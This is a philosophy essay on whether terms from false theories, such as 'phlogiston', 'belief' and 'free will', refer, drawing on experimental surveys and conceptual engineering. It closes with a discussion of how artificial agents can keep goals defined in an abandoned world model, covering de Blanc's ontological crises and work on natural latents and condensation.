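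That answer is convincing about elimination. Everyone agrees that Feynman existed, and the example doesn't help with a word from a theory that was almost entirely wrong. For such words, philosophers need judgments about unusual cases, which seem to be the judgments that vary.

Devitt suggested relying on the judgments of linguists and philosophers of language, who know more about language than undergraduates do. Machery and colleagues reply that experts' judgments also vary. Linguists who study the history of languages or their social setting are more likely to agree with the description theory about the Gödel case than semanticists and philosophers of language, who have usually read Kripke. So training may affect these judgments without making them more accurate.

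Genoveva Martí raised the more basic objection in 2009 that the researchers had asked people for a theory of how John's word refers, instead of observing how people use names themselves. As Ichikawa and colleagues point out, linguists do ask speakers whether sentences sound grammatical, but they also check what people say and write. Devitt agreed with Martí and later ran experiments on how people use names. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, told participants about a man credited with a discovery he had stolen, then asked them to judge statements that used his name. Between 81 and 95 per cent of the answers agreed with the causal-historical theory.

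Most other researchers have obtained results like those of the 2004 study. Some reworded the question to make clear whether it was about John's point of view or the narrator's. With the reworded question, Western participants tended to agree with Kripke, but most East Asian participants still did not.

More recent experiments raise the possibility that none of these surveys measured reference. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, rewrote the stories to be about tools and games instead of people. In one version, students are taught that instruments called "magnometers" measure magnetic fields, when they really measure the spectrum of light. A word for a tool plausibly applies to whatever has a certain function, and a word for a game to whatever has certain rules. If so, the causal-historical theory is false of such words, and a good test of what they refer to should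 produce few causal-historical answers.

In Toorman and Haukioja's larger experiment, which recruited 1,193 British participants, a clear majority gave the supposedly causal-historical answer to ten of the twelve rewritten stories. Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants may simply repeat what the story has told them, though they say that their results do not confirm this. With the original Gödel wording, however, 74 per cent of answers about the name were causal-historical, compared with 49 per cent for the tool word and 31 per cent for the game word. That question seems sensitive to the kind of word, so it would be too strong to say that it measures nothing about reference. But researchers cannot count every causal-historical answer as evidence for the causal-historical theory.

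### Cats, water and the catoblepas

Experiments on words for kinds of thing are more relevant to "phlogiston" and "belief" than experiments on names of people. Devitt and Porter (2021) review several in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*. In 1996 Nick Braisby and his colleagues used a version of Putnam's example of cats that turn out to be robots. Only 58 per cent of answers agreed with the causal-historical theory in one experiment, and 76 per cent did in another. A significant number of people gave the same verdict on two statements that seem to conflict: that Tibby is a cat, although we were wrong to think she was a mammal, and that Tibby is not a cat, although she is a robot controlled from Mars.

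Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, explain such results by saying that words like "cat" and "water" have two readings, one for each theory of reference, and that the setting of a conversation determines which one people use. Experiments by Tobia, Newman and Knobe support a similar view. When asked about a liquid like the one on Twin Earth, people were more likely to go by superficial properties in a legal setting and by deeper structure in a scientific one, which suggests that they have two sets of criteria for such cases.

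If "phlogiston" had two readings of this kind, "phlogiston existed" could be false on the descriptive reading and true on the causal-historical one. We would not have to choose between elimination and retention, as long as we said which reading we meant.

But people do not seem to notice that these words are ambiguous. In 2009 Jussi Jylkkä and his colleagues let participants answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 per cent did. In *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, Genone and Lombrozo (2012) found that both descriptions and causal history influence people's judgments. Devitt and Porter report that most participants in these experiments used both kinds of information, which suggests that a word has a single meaning to which both contribute. On that view, reference may be indeterminate when the two conflict, as they may for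 "phlogiston".

Devitt and Porter hoped to show that the causal-historical theory was right and that the conflicting results came from poor questions. They adapted a story from Nichols and colleagues that is almost a direct test of elimination against retention. In the story, medieval biologists described an animal called the "catoblepas", which was like a bull with scales, poisonous breath and a head so heavy it always hung down. No such animal existed, but historians have discovered that some of the biologists had seen wildebeest and formed mistaken views about them.

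Devitt and Porter first asked 80 people what textbooks on the history of science should say about the catoblepas. Thirty wrote that it was real, usually because it was the wildebeest, and 23 wrote that it never existed. The other answers were unclear or irrelevant. One person wrote, "They were actually wildebeasts so there is no such thing as Catoblepas." They then gave other groups the same story with statements to assess.

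| Task | Participants counted | Chose retention | Chose elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what textbooks should say | 53 | 57% | 43% |
| Judge whether catoblepas were real animals, falsely described | 38 | 89% | 11% |
| Judge whether catoblepas did not really exist | 40 | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Choose either statement or both | 40 | 60% | 45% |

The last row adds up to more than 100 per cent because two people chose both statements. In a further test, 62 people judged the two statements one after the other. Half of them seemed to contradict themselves, 30 by saying that both statements were true and one by saying that both were false.

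All these people had read the same facts and knew that there were wildebeest and that nothing had scales and poisonous breath. Yet changing the statement they had to judge turned a large majority for retention into a large majority for elimination. A general tendency to agree with statements may explain part of this, but Devitt and Porter think its effect is too small to explain all of it.

They conclude that the tests were faulty because the participants were not competent with a word they had only just encountered. They also give up the idea that one theory fits every word for a natural kind. Some of these words may be descriptive, some causal-historical, and some ambiguous or a combination of both. This does not answer Stich's question to Devitt about how to tell which kind of word "phlogiston" is.

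The people who called both statements true may have been less confused than they seem. One correctly explained that the creature in the story did not exist "as described" but was a real animal that people had described inaccurately. This participant may have understood "did not really exist" to mean that nothing fitted the description, which would make the two statements compatible.

These results also bear on Stich's 1991 claim that our tacit theory of reference doesn't settle whether terms from seriously false theories refer. Devitt and Porter's participants were mostly confident in their answers, and their average confidence was above 8 out of 10 whenever it was measured. But their answers depended on the question, and many accepted both verdicts. This is better evidence of a gap in the tacit theory than the disagreement Stich had found about Democritus and Mendel. However, the gap might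 exist only because "catoblepas" was new to the participants, whereas "belief" is a familiar word.

### What to ask about phlogiston and belief

We could not learn much from a survey today about what Stahl's word referred to. Most people who know the word "phlogiston" learned at the same time that there was no such thing, so they would probably repeat that. The writings of eighteenth-century chemists are better evidence of how they used the word, especially what they wrote when they changed their minds. Kirwan's announcement that he was abandoning phlogiston, for example, is better evidence than the opinions of many people who have never had to use the theory.

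For "belief", present-day speakers are the right people to ask. Researchers could describe someone whose memory works like Network A, with no separate item for each thing she knows, and ask participants to describe what she does when she looks for her keys. If they readily said she believed the keys were in the refrigerator, and kept saying so when the wording changed, this would be good evidence that people do not require beliefs to be separate states. In Papineau's terms, the claim that beliefs are separate states would not be among those that certainly define "belief", and the 1990 argument for eliminativism would fail even if human memory were like Network A. If the answers changed with the wording, as they did for the catoblepas, that claim would probably belong in his middle group, and it might be indeterminate whether beliefs exist.

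Whatever people said in a survey about what "belief" refers to, psychologists would still have to find out whether human memory contains separate states. Even a unanimous answer could be wrong, because people's tacit understanding of reference may be partly mistaken, as their tacit understanding of how objects move is. How people use the word is safer evidence than what they say about its reference, because its use helps determine its meaning.

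If people apply "belief" as Tobia and colleagues found that they apply "water", they may also require less for something to count as a belief in a courtroom than in a laboratory. A jury that asks whether a man believed his gun was loaded wants to know what he would have said and done, and may not care how his memory stored the information. A neuroscientist using a stricter sense of "belief" could then deny that the man had any beliefs without giving the jury a reason to change its verdict.

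## Keeping or dropping a word by decision

A jury and a neuroscientist may both have good reasons for using "belief" in different senses, and neither need be mistaken. If people's use of a word leaves open whether it refers to anything, perhaps they can decide on practical grounds whether to keep it. Philosophers call the work of assessing and changing concepts *conceptual engineering*, and some have defended such decisions about "free will", "race" and "belief".

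### Three senses of "a matter of choice"

Someone who says that elimination is a matter of choice could mean any of these claims:

1. It is up to us which theory of reference is true.
2. It is up to us how to sharpen a term whose reference is indeterminate.
3. It is up to us which words to use for facts we already agree on.

Suppose a town's 1950 by-law bans vehicles from its park, and people now ride electric scooters there. The council cannot decide what "vehicle" meant in 1950, because that depends on how people used the word then. If their use left open whether electric scooters count, the council can decide that they do. It can also put up a "No scooters" sign and avoid the word "vehicle".

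If we could choose which theory of reference is true, we could make it true today that Stahl was talking about oxygen three hundred years ago. That is hard to believe, because a theory of reference is supposed to describe how words already work, and liking its consequences doesn't make it accurate.

People can make an indeterminate term such as "wellbane" more precise, but only where earlier use didn't settle whether it applies. A sentence that was neither true nor false may then become true or false. People can choose which words to use even where earlier use was settled, and their choice doesn't change whether what people said in the old vocabulary was true.

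### Two readings of "free will"

Shaun Nichols has argued that we may choose between two readings of "free will". When researchers described a universe in which earlier events determined everything that happened, most participants said that people in it had no free will. Nichols also cites evidence that people think their own choices are not determined, and he assumes for the sake of argument that they are wrong. Galen Strawson concludes that free will does not exist, while Manuel Vargas concludes that it exists but is not what people thought.

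According to McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, Nichols thinks that Strawson and Vargas can both be right because "free will" is ambiguous, as some experiments suggest "cat" and "water" are. Strawson uses the term for whatever fits the popular description, and nothing does. Vargas uses it for the kind of agency people have been talking about all along, whatever that turns out to be. Since neither reading is a mistake, Nichols suggests that practical interests could help us decide which to "adopt and impose".

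Nichols thinks the word already has both senses and that we choose which to use. He does not claim that we can choose which theory of reference is true. Choosing a sense does not affect whether earlier events determine what people do.

The decision may not affect much else either. The reviewer of Nichols's book *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Nichols defends blame and the desire to punish wrongdoers whichever reading we adopt. Someone who followed him could therefore deny that free will exists and still treat people exactly as before. Nichols does think people can become less punitive by reminding themselves that their choices are determined, but the reviewer answers that people who think free will is compatible with determinism can say this too.

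Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, objects that "free will" refers to nothing on either reading, so we have nothing to choose between. He thinks people probably introduced the term to name something they seemed to notice in themselves when they acted. He imagines people who can respond to reasons as we do but never feel that they are acting freely, which is something like what people with anarchic hand syndrome experience with one hand. He thinks the imagined people would be unlikely to have come up with the concept of free will. He and Nichols agree that when we feel we are acting freely, our choices seem undetermined to us. If our choices are in fact determined, the people who introduced the term were trying to name something that did not exist.

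If a traveller saw a mirage and named the lake that seemed to lie ahead, the name would refer to nothing. But if she introduced a word for whatever was making the ground shimmer, it would refer to a layer of hot air. The feeling of acting freely presumably has a cause too, so Caruso's argument works only if people named what the feeling seemed to show them and not what produced it. McCormick similarly objects that Caruso has included a description in the baptism and so returned to the descriptive reading.

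McCormick adds that a word can still acquire a referent after a failed baptism. "Madagascar" came to name an island by accident, and people could deliberately give "free will" a new referent, as long as they admitted that they were now using it to talk about something else.

### Witches and a war crimes trial

McCormick also thinks that when much depends on a word, we should not accept both readings of it. She imagines a village healer, Anne, at a time when people burned witches. Anne's friend says there are no witches. A scholar who wants to learn about herbal remedies uses "witch" for people with Anne's kind of knowledge, and says that witches exist and that Anne is one. On Nichols's view both may be speaking truly, but what the scholar says could get Anne killed. McCormick concludes that the scholar should use the word as Anne's friend does.

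In McCormick's other example, an international tribunal is trying an autocrat called Vlad for war crimes. One of his victims, Yulia, says he freely ordered the attacks. His lawyers answer that he lacked the kind of free will that would make him deserve punishment. The tribunal has to reach a verdict, so it cannot accept that each side is right in its own sense. McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia, because protecting victims matters more than avoiding harm to wrongdoers who may not deserve it.

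The example of Anne is more convincing than the trial. The scholar loses nothing by calling her a healer, and he avoids a word that would lead her neighbours to infer that she had made a pact with the devil. The tribunal cannot solve its problem by choosing a word. If it adopts a sense in which Vlad acted freely, it still has to ask whether people who act freely in that sense deserve punishment, and his lawyers will say that they do not. It may have other good reasons to punish him, such as deterring other autocrats, but those do not depend on what "free" means.

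### Whether races exist

Mallon (2006), in *‘Race’*, argues that philosophers who seem to disagree about whether races exist mostly agree about the facts but use the word "race" differently. They all reject the old theory that each race has an inherited essence that explains how its members behave. Genetic studies have found at least as much variation within the groups people call races as between them.

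| Position | What "race" would refer to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, such as Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack | groups with an inherited essence | races do not exist |
| Constructionists, such as Charles Mills and Paul Taylor | groups that result from people classifying one another | races exist |
| Population naturalists, such as Robin Andreasen and Philip Kitcher | populations whose members have had children mostly with each other | races once existed and may still exist |

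Some of their disputes are less factual than they look. Zack wrote that no racial population had ever been completely isolated from the others. Kitcher replied that many species would fail that test as well, and pointed to low rates of marriage between black and white Americans. Mallon observes that they disagree only about how isolated a population has to be to count as a race, not about how often people in different groups have children together.

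People on different sides can also make the same political demands. A sceptic can call for compensation for Americans whom others classified as black, and a constructionist can call for compensation for black Americans.

Like Wodak, Mallon thinks that whether races exist does not settle whether to keep using racial terms, so even a correct theory of reference would leave that decision open. He would instead weigh factors such as whether racial talk encourages racism, whether it helps make up for past injustice, and how hard it would be to give up.

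The European Union has already separated these questions. Its 2000 directive on racial equality bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin. In the preamble, the EU rejects theories that separate human races exist, and states that the term "racial origin" does not imply that such theories are true.

On the constructionist reading, a decision about words could change what exists. If everyone stopped classifying people by race, there might eventually be no races in that sense. But this would not be elimination, because the races would have existed and then ended, as a club does when its members leave.

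Mallon's argument works because the parties to the dispute about race largely agree on the relevant facts. It would apply to belief only if Lycan and the eliminativist also agreed about how human memory works.

### Pinder's explication defence

Pinder (2017), in *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference*, thinks that a decision about a concept can justify relying on a theory of reference. He uses Rudolf Carnap's method of *explication*, which replaces an imprecise concept with a more exact one chosen for a purpose. Carnap held that the new concept should be similar enough to the old one, precise, fruitful (useful for stating general laws) and, less importantly, simple.

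Astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet" seems to do well by these standards. It covers eight of the nine objects that people had called planets, gives explicit conditions, and may help astronomers state more general truths.

Pinder draws two principles from the method. First, whoever introduces the new concept may stipulate what determines its extension, including which theory of reference applies to it. Second, if the explication is good, people theorising about the subject ought to replace the old concept with the new one and keep using the old word.

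He reads Andreasen's work on race this way. She defines races as branches of a family tree of human populations, so "race" in her sense refers to whatever fits that definition. If the definition is a good explication, biologists should adopt it. Evidence that people disagree about whom "Gödel" refers to in Kripke's thought experiment doesn't matter here, because she is not claiming to describe how anyone already uses "race".

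Churchland could use the same method. He could define beliefs and desires as whatever comes close enough to satisfying the laws of folk psychology. If those laws turned out to be radically false, he could conclude that there are no beliefs or desires, without having to show that a description theory is true of the ordinary word "belief".

Pinder admits that Churchland could not do this just by announcing a definition. Others would have no reason to adopt it, and could fairly complain that he was presenting a claim about his own definition as a claim about beliefs. An explication is supposed to avoid this complaint because it comes with reasons for everyone in the field to use the new concept.

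However, the reasons for Churchland's explication seem weak. If he is right about folk psychology, he is recommending a concept that applies to nothing. Pinder replies that a concept can be fruitful even though the theory behind it may be false, citing the strings of theoretical physics. That is a good reason to keep a concept while people are still testing the theory. But once psychologists had found folk psychology to be radically false, they would have little use for its concept of belief except to say that there are no beliefs.

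A referee pointed out to Pinder that the more precise a description is, the more likely it is that nothing fits it. Pinder suggested in response that an explication should be only as precise as current knowledge warrants. If psychologists defined "belief" in a way that required a separate inner state before they found out how memory works, they might eliminate beliefs only because the definition was too strict.

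A rival explication might also save beliefs from elimination. Lycan could propose that a belief is an inner state that carries information and helps guide what a person does. Pinder answers on Churchland's behalf that any concept of belief that applies to something will either be too unlike the everyday one or fail to support good explanations.

But this assumes that nothing in people's heads comes close to fitting folk psychology. If human memory worked like Network A, the state that led the woman to dial 999 would fit Lycan's definition and help to explain what she did. His concept would then be both useful and similar to the everyday one. Pinder mentions that one concept may have several good explications, but sets the problem aside for simplicity. We can't do that for "belief", because one explication would lead to elimination and another to retention.

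### What a decision does not settle

Anyone who gives an old word a new definition has to check what people used to infer from it, because readers may keep making those inferences. If biologists decided to use "race" only for branches of a family tree, their definition would imply nothing about anybody's character, but many readers would still draw conclusions about character from the word.

They would also have to be careful with evidence that others had recorded under the old word. On the tree Andreasen used, the ancestors of Southeast Asians split off from other non-African populations before northeast Asians and Europeans separated. Northeast Asians would therefore be more closely related to Europeans than to Southeast Asians, and "Asian" would not name a race. Geneticists have since redrawn parts of this tree, but the problem does not depend on the details. A hospital that had recorded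 patients as "Asian" could not use those records as evidence about a race in Andreasen's sense without learning more about the patients' ancestry.

The same would happen if psychologists decided that beliefs must be separate inner states. An opinion poll finding that most voters believed taxes were too high would still show what voters were likely to say, but it would no longer be clear evidence of what they believed in the psychologists' sense.

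Changing the definition of a word used in a law can have serious consequences. If a statute punishes only people who acted freely, a court that adopts Strawson's reading of "free", on which no one acts freely, has to acquit everyone. Legislators could rewrite the statute first, but they would have to decide whom to punish, and choosing a definition would not help them decide.

People outside a field may also ignore its decisions. In 2007 New Mexico's House of Representatives honoured Pluto's discoverer by resolving that Pluto was a planet whenever it passed through the state's night skies. The legislators made no mistake about astronomy, and Pinder's principle gave them no reason to follow the astronomers, because it is about which concepts to use when theorising about a subject.

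It is harder to say how far a word's meaning can change before people are discussing something else. McCormick thinks changing the subject is acceptable if people do it openly and give reasons. One way to check whether the subject has changed is to replace the word with its new definition and see whether the original question is still open. On the definition Pinder offers Churchland, "there are no beliefs" means nothing comes close to satisfying the laws of folk psychology. Someone could accept this and still wonder whether Lincoln believed freeing the slaves would help win the war. Historians would still need an answer, even if psychologists had no further use for the question.

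## An artificial agent whose goal was defined in an abandoned world model

A historian who can no longer use the psychologists' word "belief" can reword the question about Lincoln, but an artificial agent may have only one statement of its goal, written in the terms of a theory it has since replaced.

Peter de Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. The agents he discusses use a *world model*, an internal description of the states their surroundings can be in and how their actions change those states. AI writers often call this model an ontology. A *utility function* gives each state in the model a number, and the agent tries to reach states with high numbers. If the agent replaces its world model, the utility function may give no number to any state in the new one. The agent is then in an *ontological crisis* and cannot plan until something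 connects the old goal to the new model.

In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include atoms at all. Physicists still talk about temperature, but the agent's goal was a formula about atoms, and that formula no longer applies to anything.

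Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because a new theory of the world doesn't change which readings are possible. De Blanc objects that designers care about the world, and that sensor readings are only a proxy for it. *Ontology identification*, an article that first appeared on the website Arbital, gives the example of an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. The agent could build a device that shows the webcam pictures of diamonds, without ever making a diamond.

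### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc compares an old model, O₀, with a new one, O₁. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The procedure has four steps:

1. Look for a map, φ, that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. If no single old state matches, φ can divide the probability among several.
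2. Look for a second map, from the old model to the new one. De Blanc writes it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ.
3. Choose the two maps so that each model predicts the other as well as possible. To test a pair of maps, translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Do the same in the other direction, and compare the sensor readings too.
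4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ takes it to, weighted by probability. The result, written U∘φ, is the agent's new utility function.

Step 3 amounts to minimising this sum:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The sensor terms follow de Blanc's verbal description because his printed formula has an error in those terms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the true probabilities are p and the approximate ones are q, D is the sum of p × log(p/q), and it is zero only if p and q match exactly.

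De Blanc wants the maps to depend on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. φ should pair the states one to one if the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same.

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. His program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. The best φ from ten runs is shown below, where each column shows where φ takes one of the five squares.

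| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utility function gave 1 to old square 4 and 0 to the others, so the new utilities are the bottom row of the table. The agent should stand in new square 5, at the right end, as most people would have said.

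The translation is less accurate elsewhere. Suppose the agent is in new square 2 and moves right. The first map takes new square 2 to old square 2, and the old model predicts that the agent will reach old square 3. De Blanc's second map takes old square 3 to new square 4 with a probability of 0.715 and to new square 3, the correct answer, with a probability of 0.283. The divergence for this move is log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. No pair of maps could reduce the whole sum to zero, because the old model has too few squares to represent all five in the new one separately.

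De Blanc does not discuss other goals, but his table also applies to them. If the designer had wanted the agent in old square 3, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent would go to new square 4. That is right if the designer wanted it next to the square at the right end, perhaps to guard a door there, but wrong if the designer wanted it in the third square from the left. These were the same square in the old model, so the designer would have written the same utility function in either case. The procedure used only that function and the two models, none of which specified the designer's purpose.

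De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He meant to start discussion of the subject and hoped others would find better solutions.

### Spare change, diamonds and ghosts

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its world model contains everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function needs a list of everyday objects as input, which the new model doesn't provide.

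Dai thinks that people have avoided the robot's problem by never switching world models. They still think in terms of themselves, other people and ordinary objects, and use physics only where it improves a prediction, so they don't have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. He doubts that this would be enough in a future where minds could be copied or merged, and he takes seriously the possibility that no acceptable translation of human values exists. One commenter replied that the problem seems more likely to have too many solutions than none. Another thought that something unreal is much harder to deal with than something real but not fundamental.

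*Ontology identification* discusses a goal about something that isn't fundamental. A designer tells an agent to make as much diamond as possible, and defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. The agent's first model treats atoms as basic objects. When the agent learns about nuclei, it seems sensible to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus of six protons with its electrons, and keep making diamond. The article calls this *utility rebinding* and says that nobody had a general formula for it. It also says the problem will probably arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds while it is still learning about the world.

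Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about an AI that tries to serve someone else's goals. People mostly care about things they infer and don't directly observe, such as whether a stranger is happy, which statisticians call *latent variables*. To serve people well, the AI has to know what, if anything, the latent variables in their heads correspond to in the world. Wentworth thinks "tree" corresponds to something, because even an alien could notice that examining one tree teaches you about others. But he also asks what the AI should do if a person cares about the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts. This is close to the question theories of reference were meant to answer.

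*Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that in the usual examples, people can fairly easily tell how they would want the crisis resolved. Almost anyone would tell the diamond maker to keep making diamonds. Phlogiston is a less obvious case, because philosophers still disagree about whether the word refers to anything.

### An agent that maximises phlogiston

The following example is invented. It uses theories of reference from the philosophers discussed earlier, who were not writing about the goals of artificial agents.

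Suppose a chemist in 1770 had built an agent to maximise the amount of phlogiston in the air of a sealed vessel. The vessel holds two pieces of metal and 50 units of air, of which 10 are oxygen. The agent can heat neither piece, one piece or both. Each heated piece takes up 5 units of oxygen as it turns into a calx, so the three actions leave 10, 5 or 0 units of oxygen in the air. In the agent's original model, heated metal releases phlogiston into the air, so the agent would have heated both pieces. But it learns modern chemistry before it acts.

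The agent now needs a rule for finding phlogiston in its new model. If it looks for whatever fits the old description, it finds nothing. It could instead trace the causal history of the word, either to oxygen, as Stich did, or to de-oxygenated air, as Papineau did. The table shows how much phlogiston the agent would count under each of the three rules.

| Rule | Heat neither (10 units of oxygen left) | Heat one (5 left) | Heat both (0 left) | What the agent does |
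|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the description | 0 | 0 | 0 | has no preference |
| Follow causes to oxygen | 10 | 5 | 0 | heats neither |
| Follow causes to de-oxygenated air | 0 | 20 | 40 | heats both |

The bottom row counts 4 units of de-oxygenated air for each unit of oxygen removed, because a fifth of the original air was oxygen.

Two chemists who agree about all the gases in the vessel and disagree only about the word "phlogiston" can run the laboratory in the same way. These agents also agree about the gases, yet one removes all the oxygen and another leaves it alone, because their goals depend on the word. The chemists, too, would behave differently if their employer paid them by the unit of phlogiston.

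The top row assumes that the agent is certain of modern chemistry. Suppose instead that it gives the old theory one chance in a million, and that each heated piece would add one unit of phlogiston if the old theory were true. The three actions then have expected scores of 0, one millionth and two millionths. The agent has no other goal, so it heats both pieces, even though it is almost sure there is no phlogiston. *Ontology identification* describes a similar but stranger agent that can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. If it saw evidence of quantum physics, it would conclude that a huge computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the world outside the simulation.

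An agent might also be unsure which of the two causal rules is right and average their scores. If it averages the numbers in the table, the results are 5, 12.5 and 20, so it heats both pieces. But if it first rescales each rule's scores to run from 0 to 1, every action averages 0.5 and it has no preference. No fact about phlogiston determines which average it should take. *Ontology identification* recommends that an agent ask its programmers about such ambiguities instead of averaging over them. It adds that this could fail if the agent has defined its programmers as things made of carbon atoms and can no longer find any.

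De Blanc's procedure gives an answer without looking for phlogiston. In the old model, the air in the vessel has three possible states: it has no phlogiston, is half full of it, or is full of it. Heating a piece of metal moves the air to the next state, and in the last state metal no longer turns into a calx. In the new model, the states are 10, 5 and 0 units of oxygen, and heating a piece moves the air through them in the same way. Suppose the agent's only sensor is a fine wire, which tarnishes when hot unless the air is in its last state. The two models then have the same structure, so φ has to pair 0 units of oxygen with air that is full of phlogiston. The agent heats both pieces, as it would have before it learned modern chemistry.

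This agrees with the rule that picks de-oxygenated air, but for a different reason. Papineau's causal theorist asks which gas the chemists named, while de Blanc's map matches whole states of the vessel, so it doesn't have to identify phlogiston with any gas.

### When one model's concepts carry over to another

De Blanc's procedure always produces a map, even when the best possible map is poor. More recent work is about when a translation is guaranteed to exist.

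The main result comes from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants to be sure that the value of Bob's variable determines the value of hers, whatever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell assume that each variable satisfies a condition they call *mediation*, which means that once its value is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.

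They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies *redundancy*, meaning that X₁ alone is enough to determine its value, and so is X₂ alone. They call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring any fair-sized portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and two portions far apart have nothing else in common.

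Redundancy means that X₁ and X₂ each carry the value of Alice's variable, so they share that information. Mediation means that Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must determine Alice's. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, which trivially accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's even then, X₁ must determine it, and the same argument applies to X₂.

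The result also holds approximately. Suppose that Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results nearly always match, so the side that comes up more often almost satisfies redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing all the tosses in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other batch's result. Their theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about Carol's result.

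They suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether a concept will survive a change of theory. They do not discuss phlogiston, but their conditions seem to fit part of the phlogiston theory fairly well. Let X₁ and X₂ be the amounts of metal that two samples of air, taken from different parts of the vessel, can turn into calx. A follower of Stahl would explain both amounts by how full of phlogiston the air is. Either sample is enough to reveal this, and the samples have nothing else relevant in common. If a modern chemist makes the same predictions about the samples, whatever she uses to explain the results must determine how "full of phlogiston" the air is. She can calculate it by dividing the remaining units of oxygen by ten and subtracting the result from 1. The theorem only requires the two theories to agree about X₁ and X₂, so they may disagree about what a heated metal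 weighs.

So if the agent's goal was to make the air as full of phlogiston, in this sense, as possible, the goal carries over and the agent should heat both pieces. But the theorem carries over only a quantity, much as "richer in phlogiston" has a modern counterpart although the metals contain no phlogiston. It does not show that phlogiston exists, so it does not help an agent whose goal was to collect the substance itself.

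Many concepts may not meet the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist, and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes the literature on natural latents for its big gaps and its shortage of precisely worked examples.

Sam Eisenstat has developed a related theory called condensation, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025). Demski imagines the manager of an information desk who has to divide everything the clerks might need among a set of notebooks. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook relevant to any of them. To keep the pile small, the manager should put whatever several answers have in common into its own notebook. For example, one notebook on differential equations can serve questions about both fluids and animal populations.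 Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same information efficiently enough will produce approximately equivalent notebooks, so each can translate the other's concepts. *Elementary condensation* (2026) summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are.

Eisenstat is more cautious in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). Under strong conditions, he expects the concepts in two schemes to match one to one. Under weaker conditions, a few concepts in one scheme jointly determine each concept in the other. His example is a *random walk*, a path that goes up or down at random at every step. Two people could summarise a long walk by recording its height at different points. Their records would not match one to one, but each record would be fairly predictable from a few of the other person's. Eisenstat says he would like to better understand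 which real cases the theorems cover.

A goal attached to a single concept could be hard to translate between schemes like these. If three new variables together determine an old one, the agent can still calculate the old one approximately and pursue it. But if it pushes that quantity to an extreme, it may reach states where the approximation is bad.

*Condensation and relevance* (2026) notes that both theories also assume two agents already agree about a few variables, such as instrument readings, and then argue that the agents will share more abstract concepts as well. Demski prefers to think of these variables in Eisenstat's theory as the questions that interest us. If so, two chemists who ask different questions about the same vessel might organise what they know differently without either being wrong. For example, a chemist who asks only what will burn in the air needs to know how much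 of its capacity to support burning is used up, while one who asks what everything weighs needs to know where the oxygen went.

### Whether the outcome is chosen or discovered

The agent's program determines what it will do with the vessel. Anyone who can read the program or run a copy of it can find out whether the agent follows the oxygen rule, the de-oxygenated-air rule or neither. If the program has no rule for a new model, the agent may stop, as Dai's robot did. The designer can choose the program, but that is not a choice about what "phlogiston" referred to.

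The designer's intentions may settle the separate question of what the goal meant. Suppose the chemist wanted to keep old papers in the vessel and asked for phlogiston because nothing burns in air full of it. Then the agent should heat both pieces, and an agent that preserves the oxygen has misunderstood its instructions. The chemist might instead have wanted phlogiston for turning calx back into metal. Hydrogen would have done that for many metals, but none of the three actions produces any. In both cases, interpreting the goal requires learning about the chemist as well as the air.

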